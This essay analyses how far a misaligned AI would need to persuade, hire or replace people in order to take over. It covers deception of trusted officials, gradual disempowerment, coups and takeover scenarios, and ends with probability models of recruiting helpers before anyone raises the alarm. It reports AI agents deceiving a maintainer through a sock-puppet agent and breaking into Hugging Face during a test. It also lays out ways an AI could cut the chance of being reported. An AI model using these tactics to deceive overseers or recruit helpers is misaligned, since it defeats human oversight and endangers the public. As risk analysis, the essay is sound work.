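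The essay on human proxies answers the friend by citing revolutions and dictators. Revolutions are common, and people can engineer them to some extent; much of Leninism is advice on destabilising a stable society. Dictators have also held power for life, which should not happen if rivals quickly correct every imbalance. The essay concludes that the market for power may be roughly efficient in quiet times but fails when a political genius meets a crisis.

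This doesn't quite refute the objection, which is only that nobody can count on succeeding. Some people get rich in efficient markets too. Refuting the objection would require showing that skill makes success likely, and the history of failed schemers suggests that it usually doesn't. But the dictators do weaken the assumption that noticing a threat is enough to stop it. Hitler's opponents could read his plans in advance and still failed to keep him out of power.

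Cegłowski argued that the less intelligent side can win a conflict. His example was the Australian soldiers who set out in the 1930s, with machine guns mounted on trucks, to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The emus scattered and survived. MIRI replied that repeated encounters favour the side that learns faster. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and now use poison and birth control. If society adapts to an AI, the AI can also adapt to society. However, people had repeated encounters with rats because the rats could not switch them off after the first one, and people might be able to do that to an AI.

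Rivals may also have persuasive AI of their own. The researchers whose experiments Clark describes say that AI that outperforms human experts could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful. If it becomes cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities or public defenders compete with richer opponents. One reader of the essay on proxies expected the second outcome, with power spread more evenly. Another replied that a misaligned AI acting for itself would presumably not lend its abilities to people with other aims. That is true, but its opponents could use other AI systems, and would be at a serious disadvantage only if those systems were much less capable or also misaligned.

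### If the helpers are few, or do not know

Most of the critic's doubts about leadership become irrelevant if a plan needs only one or two people. Someone can do an afternoon's work in a laboratory without feeling the devotion to an AI that Napoleon's soldiers felt for him. The AI doesn't need a front man, and a single payment can go through before anyone thinks of freezing the account. The critic also doubts that so little help could build a new weapon, and that objection still applies.

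A plan could also use many people who do not know its purpose. Companies already get large numbers of people to cooperate without converting them to a cause. An employee at a packaging firm doesn't have to believe in the client's product, or even know what goes in the boxes. People do resist requests against their interests, but that offers little protection here, because these people see nothing in the request that threatens them. Their vigilance still limits what the AI can ask, since each task has to look ordinary to the person doing it. The plan also has to work even if some of them discuss their tasks with each other.

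Institutions can interfere with an AI's plan even when none of its helpers know about it. A bank can block a suspicious transfer whether or not the account holder knows its purpose, and a supplier can refuse an honest customer's order. Using fewer helpers, or helpers who know less, makes it less likely that one of them will raise the alarm, but these other checks remain, and the AI still needs people to do physical work.

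The bottleneck argument is stronger when the AI aims to rule people rather than kill them. Ruling requires police, soldiers and officials to carry out orders every day for years, and they can see much of what they are doing. An AI might deceive a policeman about who ordered him to arrest a crowd of protesters, but he would still know that he was arresting them, and he could refuse.

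## The view that AI could sway millions because they rely on it

Writers who take a third position accept that an AI might have to influence a great many people, but they expect it to do so as an adviser those people already trust. By then, people would be consulting AI about most things, and it would be right so often that they no longer checked its answers. In the bottleneck argument, by contrast, persuasion means an outsider making a request of someone who has good reason to refuse.

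*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that comparing the AI to a salesman is a mistake, because a customer knows that a salesman wants something and can walk away. Someone who has had good advice from an assistant for a year has good reason to keep taking it, and may not notice when some of it is false.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant answers a thousand questions a month for an official and gets one in a hundred wrong. She would have to check about a hundred answers to find one mistake, so she soon stops checking most of them. If she still checks one in twenty, and the assistant tells one deliberate lie a month, she will come across a lie about once every twenty months. She will probably assume it is an honest mistake, since the assistant makes ten of those a month.

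If the assistant also summarises her letters, the news and the reports she has no time to read, it can mislead her by leaving things out. The post's author suspects that an AI could do most of its persuading by stressing the evidence on one side and ignoring the rest, but admits this is little more than a hunch.

Daily use also gives an AI more time to influence people than a political campaign has, since a campaign gets only a few seconds of most people's attention. Friends and spouses have years, and most of us can think of an opinion we picked up from one of them.

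### The politician and the adviser

The post's main example is a busy politician whose AI is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. It tells her that he is secretly undermining her, and over the next month other evidence seems to confirm this. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. A think tank report, fabricated by an AI, has graphs that seem to show his foreign policy advice was consistently poor. She also gets many emails from constituents who want action on the issue he told her to ignore. Some are real and some are synthetic, and algorithms have amplified them all.

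She asks the AI for the evidence against its accusation, and it gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find. She also remembers dismissing its warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. So she believes it this time. Half a dozen sources seem to agree, although all of them trace back in some way to the same AI.

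This could fool even a careful politician, because comparing several sources doesn't help when the sources are not independent. An AI has already tried a crude version of the trick. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a safety evaluation of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and told the maintainer that the request was reasonable. This is the same kind of deception, though inventing one witness is much easier than controlling what a politician sees for a month.

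The post assumes a far more capable AI than today's, one that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. It also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive people, that different AIs collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. Even then, the author expects that the AI could persuade most people only of "slightly crazy" things, such as that a loyal adviser is a traitor, and could not convince them that one plus one is three.

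One commenter asked what catastrophe an AI could persuade people into that human advisers could not already have caused. The author had no example, but suggested that many decisions might be catastrophic together even if none was on its own. This is the weakest part of the argument. Getting rid of one adviser removes an obstacle, but the AI would have to do something similar in many offices, and the post does not explain which decisions would add up to a disaster.

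### Slow adoption, stubborn people and the truth

One objection is that governments adopt technology too slowly for AI to advise the people who matter. The post replies that AI is already in a position to do so. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A senior American general said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". While Rob Ashton was running for the leadership of Canada's New Democratic Party on a promise to protect workers from AI, he or his staff used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit.

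These cases show that officials use AI, but not how often they act on its output. Another commenter gives an example in which they did. British police kept Israeli fans away from a football match, partly because an AI had made up an earlier visit to Britain by the Israeli team. The false claim affected an official decision even though nobody was trying to deceive the police, but it was discovered, and the local police chief resigned.

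A second objection is Mercier's point that people resist messages that go against their interests. The post answers that people can have a strong incentive to believe an AI in general, whatever they think of a particular claim. The politician believes the accusation because believing the AI has served her well on everything else. People also judge a claim by what their colleagues and superiors think, how often they hear it, whether it fits their existing views and what they would gain from believing it. An AI that advises the whole office can influence most of these. The post suggests that the AI would have most trouble with people who actively check what it tells them, but that few officials would keep checking, because those who distrust their AI would work more slowly and fall behind those who trust it.

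Checking an AI's answers by questioning the AI can also backfire. MIT Sloan describes a study that followed 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG as they worked with a language model. When they questioned its answers, the model produced more forceful arguments for its suggestions, even when the suggestions were wrong. The politician makes the same mistake when she asks the AI for evidence against its own claim instead of calling the think tank.

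The third objection is that people harmed by a lie will speak up and expose it. The post replies that the AI may filter out what they say. Even if one of them gets through, for instance by walking into the politician's office, the politician may treat the protest as one argument against many. That is plausible if the visitor is a stranger, but less so if he is an adviser she has trusted for years.

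One historical example offered is how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. This is a weak example of people clinging to a false belief, because the executives profited from the claim and may not have believed it. Most people also learned the truth about smoking eventually, but that took decades, and an AI might need only a few months.

### Is it persuasion?

The commenter who asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of also compared AIs to the technical advisers politicians already have. Many of these advisers are mildly "misaligned" because they exaggerate the threats from their own field or have political biases. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless events became so complicated that leaders could no longer follow what was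 happening and had to defer to AI on nearly everything.

The author replied that a human adviser struggles to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians have so far done the important thinking themselves. An AI would be both an adviser and a personal assistant. It would summarise documents and conversations as well as comment on them, so politicians would depend on it even for the facts they used to judge its advice.

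The commenter then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thought it odd to call this persuasion. This objection is reasonable, because people can defer to an AI for its competence even if it is no better at arguing than they are. Experiments on how well AI argues, such as the ones Clark describes, are therefore weak evidence of how much power an AI could gain through deference.

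### Better tools for human persuaders

AI could also affect what millions of people believe by helping human persuaders. Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, considered this possibility when GPT-3 was new. He was thinking of tools that analyse audiences, choose what appears in people's feeds, chat with people directly, or coach a human persuader during a conversation. Most of these already existed in weak forms, and he expected them to improve well before AI could match humans at everything.

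Small improvements in persuasion tools might matter a great deal. If a tool makes a political message spread 10% better at each round of sharing, and nothing else limits it, after twenty rounds the message will have reached nearly seven times as many people as a rival that started with the same audience. Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species competing for territory. If only some ideologies get the best tools, he expects fewer, stronger ones to remain, with followers who are harder to win back.

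He expected this to make people only somewhat worse at working out what is true, not to drive the world insane, because progress would be gradual and defences would improve too. But a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing dangers, including those from AI, so a misaligned AI could benefit from the confusion without manipulating anybody. Kokotajlo gave about a 5% chance that this problem was more important than making AI pursue the right goals.

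### The case against worrying about AI disinformation

For its 2024 report on global risks, the World Economic Forum surveyed about 1,500 experts and policymakers, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the greatest risk of the next two years. Sceptics think this fear rests on a mistaken idea of how politics works. Expensive political campaigns routinely have very little effect. When people do change their minds, the change often fades and rarely affects how they vote. People who fear that AI will swing an election usually admit that it couldn't make them vote for a party they hate.

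People also choose what to read and watch. Most of those who follow the news get it from established outlets, and the minority who seek out conspiracy theories mostly believe them already. An AI spreading lies online would have to win an audience from broadcasters and newspapers with long-standing reputations, which would be eager to expose it. Governments, large companies and the mainstream media will also probably have better AI than the propagandists who attack them, so they can answer false claims and detect fake accounts.

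These are good reasons to doubt that a stranger with a chatbot could win over a country, but they are less convincing when the AI is one that people already consult. Such an AI would probably still fail to turn a lifelong socialist into a conservative, and might make her suspicious if it tried. But few people have firm opinions about which company should supply a ministry's software, and decisions like that could matter more to an AI seeking power than an election result.

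The point about audiences doesn't apply here, because people chose the AI and have come to trust it. Established institutions' better AI is no protection if it is itself misaligned, and an official who relies on it would be worse off than one with no AI. Reputation still offers some protection, because a company whose assistant lies to customers can lose them to rivals, and those rivals have a strong incentive to look for the lies.

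### Rival advisers

People may need such help because they can't supervise a much cleverer adviser on their own. Egan (2026) reported in August, in *Godfather of AI*, that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, does not think people will keep control of AI simply by outthinking it. Field reported that Hinton, in Toronto in November, compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Hinton said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

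But a less capable supervisor can get help. Someone who doesn't understand accounts can hire a second accountant to check the first one's work. Similarly, the politician could ask an AI from another company to check the accusation against her adviser.

This might not work in the politician example. The second AI would have to want to expose the first, and even AIs with different goals might benefit from colluding. It would also need access to the relevant evidence, which few offices would provide unless they had planned for it. If the two AIs argued in front of the politician, she might believe the wrong one, stop trusting both, or dismiss the lie as an ordinary error. Researchers are studying how to get reliable answers from debates between AIs, but nobody can yet guarantee that the honest side will win.

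This is perhaps too gloomy about simple facts. The second AI can discover that the think tank's figures are false just by looking up the original data, without having to win a debate about the adviser's character. It would be less useful on questions of judgement, such as whether his advice was wise, because there may be nothing to look up.

A second opinion also helps little if it comes from the same model. Suppose each of three officials has a one in ten chance of believing a false claim. If they judge it independently, all three will believe it only one time in a thousand. If they all rely on one assistant's summary, all three might believe it as often as one time in ten. The same problem would affect safety reviewers who all rely on one AI.

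Relying on one model also has an advantage. If someone catches it lying, that warns everyone who uses it, and its developer can try to train the lie out of every copy at once. A model that tells the same lie to thousands of people therefore takes a larger risk than one that deceives a single politician. The post suggests making coordinated lies harder by not giving all the copies used across a government one large shared memory. It also suggests rewarding AIs that report their own lies.

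### Losing influence without deception

All these defences are aimed at lies, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI deceived anyone or tried to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do largely because they need people.

In one of their examples, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, transport workers and baristas want wages, and customers have money to spend because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers stop paying people to do it, and what people want has less effect on what the economy produces. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI companies'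 profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

No one has to intend this outcome. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them, which pushes it to hand decisions over too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version, in which people remain rich but have less and less say in what happens, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. They accept that people might notice and try to stop it. But companies that gain from replacing workers can use their new wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use either to defend their position.

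On this account, an AI doesn't have to manipulate anyone, although almost everybody contributes to the catastrophe. The account also weakens the bottleneck argument where it seemed strongest, because a policeman's freedom to refuse an order protects people only as long as the state needs policemen. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

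Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but none in which a loss provokes people to resist. He thinks societies reflect on what is happening to them, and that people form movements, demand new policies and push back when they feel that someone is taking away their freedom. He therefore expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist.

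Judging by history, Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage once AI can replace their members. So resistance is much more likely to work if it comes early, while most of the economy still depends on human labour.

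## The view that catastrophe needs little or no persuasion

A misaligned AI might not have to change anyone's mind, because it could replace the people it depends on with other AIs, machines or paid workers, as an employer replaces strikers. Some writers therefore think that the question of how many people it would have to manipulate is badly posed.

### Outnumbering people

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument does not assume that the AIs are unusually persuasive, or even much cleverer than people. He starts with an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and considers how many copies of it there would be.

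The number of copies of an AI that could run at once depends on how much more computation it takes to train the AI than to run it. If training takes as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years, a developer that can use that much computation again can run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra to arrive at several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions.

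An AI with that many copies wouldn't have to recruit a human programmer, lawyer or accountant. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to defeat us using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

Karnofsky accepts that our ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks they could find servers that nobody would switch off. They might get human allies to rent property for them, or stay on a company's servers while pretending to do the company's work. Both methods involve some influence over people. The allies have to agree to help, and misleading a company about its own servers is deception even if the AIs never talk to anyone. Karnofsky's scenario therefore includes manipulation, but only as one of several routes,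 and the AIs might succeed without it.

The 2022 critique of takeover scenarios expresses doubt that sheer numbers would achieve so much. Researchers now publish more than a hundred times as many academic papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet science has not obviously sped up. The critic suspects that progress is often limited by data and equipment rather than by the number of people thinking. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in about a day, is a poor guide to science because it could learn by playing against itself, whereas a chemist has to do experiments.

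In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that in many industries, prices and performance improve predictably as people put in more effort, and that AIs would share ideas much faster than people do. Both could well be right about different kinds of work. Hundreds of millions of copies might write software or improve a design very quickly and then wait months for the result of a test.

### When AI already runs things

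Karnofsky's AIs still have to get hold of property and weapons. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a world in which people have already given AI control of most of what it would need. He called this the most likely route to catastrophe. In that world, AI systems run the factories, warehouses and data centres, design and operate robots, write most computer code and make most financial trades. They would also fight any war. People who work in these fields depend on AI to tell them what is going on. AI also does most of the policing of other AI, because decisions come too fast for humans to follow.

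Christiano doesn't think such a world is bad in itself, and he expects something like it even if all goes well. Most of us already don't know how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody does, but in his scenario there may be no human who knows. If all the AI systems wanted to disempower humanity, he thinks they would probably succeed. They wouldn't have to persuade anyone to hand over the factories, because they would already be operating them.

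This account has to explain why so many systems would turn against people at once. If only one did, the others could stop it or warn someone. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, where rebelling may make sense for each AI, but only if it expects the others to join in. Systems trained in similar ways might share the same flaw. A war could then set off the revolt by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems, or a few systems could begin and encourage others to follow. The most important persuasion in this scenario might therefore be between AIs.

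Some people would probably have to be deceived first, however. Developers who can't follow an AI's decisions have to train it by rewarding results that look good. The AI may then learn to make bad results look good, for instance by flattering the people who judge it or falsifying records. If developers catch and penalise it, it may learn either to behave honestly or to cheat only where nobody will notice, and Christiano says it is unclear which. An AI that learned to cheat unnoticed would be deceiving the people who check it, and their mistaken confidence would help it to spread.

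Christiano called his conclusions speculative and did not consider such outcomes very likely, putting the chance at "tens of percent". He also thought "we'd probably be OK" if every system trained with deep learning (the method behind modern AI) had turned against people when he gave his talk in February 2023. AI does far more work today, but people still staff power stations and most factories.

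### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents did serious harm without persuading any human to help them. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

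This is some evidence for Christiano's idea that AIs could encourage each other to misbehave. But all the agents came from one company, so it is only weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over people.

The attack also fell far short of a catastrophe. The agents broke into one company, and OpenAI moved to contain them when it discovered what they had done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

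### Soldiers who can't refuse

Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order, leak it or desert. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and military planners, whoever controls the AI could seize power with very little help. They are mainly concerned with human plotters, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company.

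They describe three ways this could happen. A leader might have AI systems built to obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. Someone might secretly train a loyalty into systems that other people later use. Or a few people might have sole access to AI exceptionally good at something useful in a coup, such as hacking or designing weapons.

A misaligned AI could take advantage of such a coup. A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines has to trust the AI that controls them, and he has got rid of the people who might have stopped it. A successful coup would be weak evidence that the AI was obedient, since it could have kept the power instead of handing it over. But a misaligned AI might also hand over power at first, if serving the ruler for a few years was the easiest way to get more machines.

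Once machines do the work of police and soldiers, the AI needs only the ruler's trust, or nobody's if it can take control of the machines without him. People could still refuse before then, since legislators have to pay for the machines, generals have to accept them and engineers have to install them. But a general who approves a purchase of armed robots is probably thinking about a foreign enemy, and may not realise that he is giving up the army's ability to disobey.

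### Hiring people instead of persuading them

Until machines can do most physical work, an AI can pay people to do it. The workers need a plausible task and enough money, but they do not have to change any of their beliefs.

In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Its home page reads "Give your AI a body". JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent, usually working for a company or a developer, searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays when the person has done it.

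Most of the tasks have been small and rather odd. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions holding up a sign saying an AI had paid for it ($100), photographing things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing" ($5), and collecting a parcel from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, but its home page does not say how many jobs people have completed. The best independent count is from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, who downloaded all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch:

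| Status of the task | Number |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Some places filled | 9 |

Records for 35 of the 37 completed tasks showed that the requester had not taken on any workers, so at most two look like ordinary finished jobs. But the records may leave out some work. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Other applicants may also have done tasks without being paid.

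Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rentahuman* gives a much larger figure, nearly 11,000 tasks. The difference is probably because the site counts places for workers, and a single task can have hundreds. The 303 tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar found had 12,049 places in total, exactly the number of "bounties" the home page then showed. Neither figure measures completed work.

Other reports also suggest that RentAHuman offers little paid work. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) gives a second-hand account of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. According to this account, a researcher downloaded the site's data and found no completed bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and contrasts them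 with RentAHuman, so its account calls for some caution. If it is accurate, the number of sign-ups greatly exaggerates how many people wanted the work.

It is also unclear how many employers were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 tasks came through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body". The researchers thought its detailed instructions and the timing of its posts were consistent with an AI acting on its own. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, including all those that used the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was an AI.

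RentAHuman therefore shows that software can offer people work, but not that AI has organised human labour on any scale. Its lack of business doesn't show that an AI would fail to hire people, because the AI could use an ordinary freelance website with far more customers. MIRI suggested this when it proposed hiring somebody to catch Cegłowski's cat. A freelancer would probably care more about being paid than about who the client was.

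The people who run such websites can still obstruct an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 51 tasks the researchers had judged suspicious and only one harmless task. Such rules are much less useful against errands that are innocent when taken individually. But an AI that can hire people only for innocent errands still has to turn those errands into something dangerous.

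### Weapons, factories and electricity

That could take many years, which is the strongest objection to the idea that an AI can do without persuasion. The 2022 critique points out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A factory for computer chips costs billions of dollars, and designing a chip and getting it into production takes years. An AI might produce the designs in an afternoon, but it would still need time to build and test what it had designed, and so much activity would be hard to keep secret.

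An AI might take less time than the examples suggest. Budget disputes, changing requirements and concern for test pilots' safety slow peacetime government projects. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project produced atomic bombs in about three years, but it employed more than 100,000 people. Most of them did not know they were working on a bomb, so a large workforce can help build a weapon without agreeing to its purpose. But the US government paid them, guarded the sites and could use the war to explain the secrecy. All of that would be much harder for an AI without a government behind it.

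An AI also depends on people for electricity, cooling and replacement parts for its computers. A member of Christiano's audience suggested that a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed, and Christiano agreed that this was plausible. But the failure would also shut down most of the AI's computers. An AI might accept that if it wanted only to destroy, but if it had longer-term goals, it would have to keep the engineers alive and working until it had robots to replace them.

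Robots are a long way from replacing all those people. They are good at repeating the same movements in places designed for them, such as a car assembly line, but much less reliable at unexpected repairs in unfamiliar places. The jobs on RentAHuman are modest evidence of the same weakness, since some tasks offered there in 2026 only involved holding a sign or fetching a parcel, which takes far less skill than running a power station.

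Karnofsky and Christiano can reply that people will solve much of this problem for the AI. Companies have commercial reasons to build robots and automated factories, so the years of development could be over before any AI showed hostility. This is a good answer if the AI is patient and people keep giving it more to run, but a much weaker one if the AI has just escaped from its developers with only some money and an internet connection. The patient AI also has to keep convincing its developers that it is safe while it waits.

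## How the odds change with the numbers approached, needed and alarmed

Until machines can do its physical work, an AI has to find people who will help before anyone stops it. Its chances depend on how many people it can approach, how many must agree and how many raise the alarm. A small probability model can separate these effects. The inputs below are illustrative, so the results show how each assumption changes the odds but do not forecast what a real AI could do.

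### One helper among many, or several particular people

Let p be the chance that one approach succeeds, meaning that the person does what the AI asks. Each person then refuses with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all n people refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and the AI approaches 300 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 95%. An AI a tenth as persuasive would need to approach about 3,000 people for the same odds, and one ten times as persuasive would need to approach 29. An AI can therefore make up for being less persuasive by approaching more people. This supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because the laboratory helper they describe could be any of a large number of people.

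The odds are very different if k particular people must all agree, because the chance of success is then p^k. Even if p is 20%, an AI that needs three people wins over all of them only 0.8% of the time. For an even chance, p would have to be about 79%. This supports the bottleneck argument, and it is the reasoning behind rules that require several people to approve a dangerous act. If the plan needs nobody, as on the fourth view, k is zero and p doesn't matter.

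A plan can also need many people without needing anyone in particular. If p is 1%, an AI that needs ten interchangeable helpers has a 95% chance of recruiting them after nearly 1,600 approaches. If it needed ten particular people, its chance of recruiting them all would be one in a hundred billion billion. So the bottleneck argument can't rest on the number of helpers alone. Recruiting a thousand interchangeable helpers would take a little over 100,000 approaches, which a computer could easily make. But more than 100,000 people would have turned the AI down, and some of them would tell someone about it.

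### The race between success and alarm

Let r be the chance that the person reports the approach to someone who can stop the AI. Each approach now ends in a success, a report or nothing. If the AI keeps going until one of the first two happens, the approaches that lead to nothing make no difference, and the chance that a success comes first is

p/(p + r)

With p at 1% and r at 5%, the probability of one success before the first report is p/(p + r), or about 17%. It doesn't depend on how many people the AI could approach, because a report ends the attempt however many are left. The probability of three successes before the first report is (p/(p + r))^3, or about 0.5%. The bottleneck argument is much stronger here than in the version without alarm, since even interchangeable helpers become hard to recruit.

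The formula also shows that an AI could gain a lot by being less alarming. Doubling p to 2% raises the chance of one success from 17% to 29%. Cutting r to 1% raises it to 50%, which would otherwise require the AI to be five times as persuasive. A request that people tend to ignore may therefore be safer for the AI than a more persuasive one that some people would report to the police.

All this assumes that the first report is enough. In practice, the person who receives it may think it is a joke, or may not have the authority to do anything. If nobody responds until the tenth report, the AI fails to find one helper only if all ten reports come before any success. Its chance of success is therefore

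1 − (r/(p + r))^10

which is 84% with the same p and r. Its chance of finding three helpers in time rises from 0.5% to about 32%. A slow response therefore does more for the view that a few people are enough than a large improvement in persuasion would.

The AI could also send all 300 messages at once, so that nobody could react to the first report before the last message arrived. It would again have a 95% chance that somebody agreed, but it should expect about fifteen reports. Those may come too late to stop a task that takes ten minutes, while a task that takes a month gives the authorities much longer to find the helper.

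*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) gives some idea of how often people report phishing, which is fraudulent email that imitates a trusted sender. The study followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months. The company sent them simulated phishing emails and gave them a button for reporting anything suspicious. Employees fell for the emails 4,885 times, for example by entering a password on a fake website. Each of the eight emails drew between 832 and 2,538 reports, so there were at least 8,000 in all. On those totals, p/(p + r) is at most about 37%, although some of the emails carried warnings that made people less likely to fall for them.

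The reports also came quickly, with about 10% arriving within five minutes of the email and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, employees would send between 8 and 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes. A department that acted on the first report could therefore stop a slow recruiter almost at once.

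An AI might do better than these averages by choosing its targets. Employees who used computers daily, but only for repetitive work in specialised software, were the most likely to be deceived. They also had the lowest reporting rate, 7.6% of the simulated emails, compared with 22% for frequent computer users with more varied work. An AI that approached only the first group would improve both p and r. People outside a company may also report less, because they have no report button and may not know whom to tell.

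### When people's decisions are not independent

The 95% in the first example depends on one person's refusal not being evidence about how the next person will respond. Suppose instead that the AI's story is equally likely to work on 2% of people or on nobody, and the AI doesn't know which. The average p is still 1%, but 300 approaches now succeed only about half the time. Approaching 3,000 people would hardly help, because there would still be an even chance that the story works on nobody.

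This is a realistic worry for an AI that uses the same story on everyone, since some emails in the phishing study deceived many more people than others. But an AI could write several stories. If it sent two unrelated stories to 150 people each, and each story had the same 50% chance of being good, its chance of success would rise from 50% to about 73%. With ten stories sent to 30 people each, it would rise to 92%. Human fraudsters can do this too, but writing and keeping up ten stories takes them far more effort.

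Some employees clicked on several of the phishing emails, which suggests that they were easier to deceive in general. Such differences between people do not reduce the AI's chance of finding one helper if it chooses people at random, and they increase that chance if it can tell who is gullible.

When several particular people must all agree, the AI is more likely to succeed if their decisions depend on the same thing. Suppose the AI's story is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the three people in the earlier example has a 40% chance of agreeing if it is good and no chance if it is bad. Each still has a 20% chance of agreeing overall, but the chance that all three agree rises from 0.8% to 3.2%. If all three simply follow the same AI adviser, like the officials who relied on one assistant's summary, that chance is 20%. This supports the writers who worry about reliance on AI.

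Reports are not independent either. One newspaper story about a strange online recruiter could make its readers less likely to agree and more likely to call the police. The AI's later approaches would then have worse odds than its first, and the odds of success would fall most for a plan that needed many helpers.

### How long can people keep a secret?

The reports considered so far come from people the AI approached. Helpers can also give a plan away after joining it, and they have many opportunities to do so if the plan lasts for years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) proposed a formula for this risk. Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, require more secrecy than people can keep.

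Suppose N people know a secret and each has a chance q of revealing it in any year. (Grimes writes p for this rate, which here already stands for successful persuasion.) All of them stay silent for a year with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of a leak that year is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Grimes treats leaks as independent events that occur at this rate. The chance of exposure within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))

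where e is about 2.718. To estimate q, he took three conspiracies that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Conspiracy | People counted | Years | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
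| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators. Even so, he found that no more than about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 for ten years. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference, as his formula shows when applied to groups of various sizes over five years:

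| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
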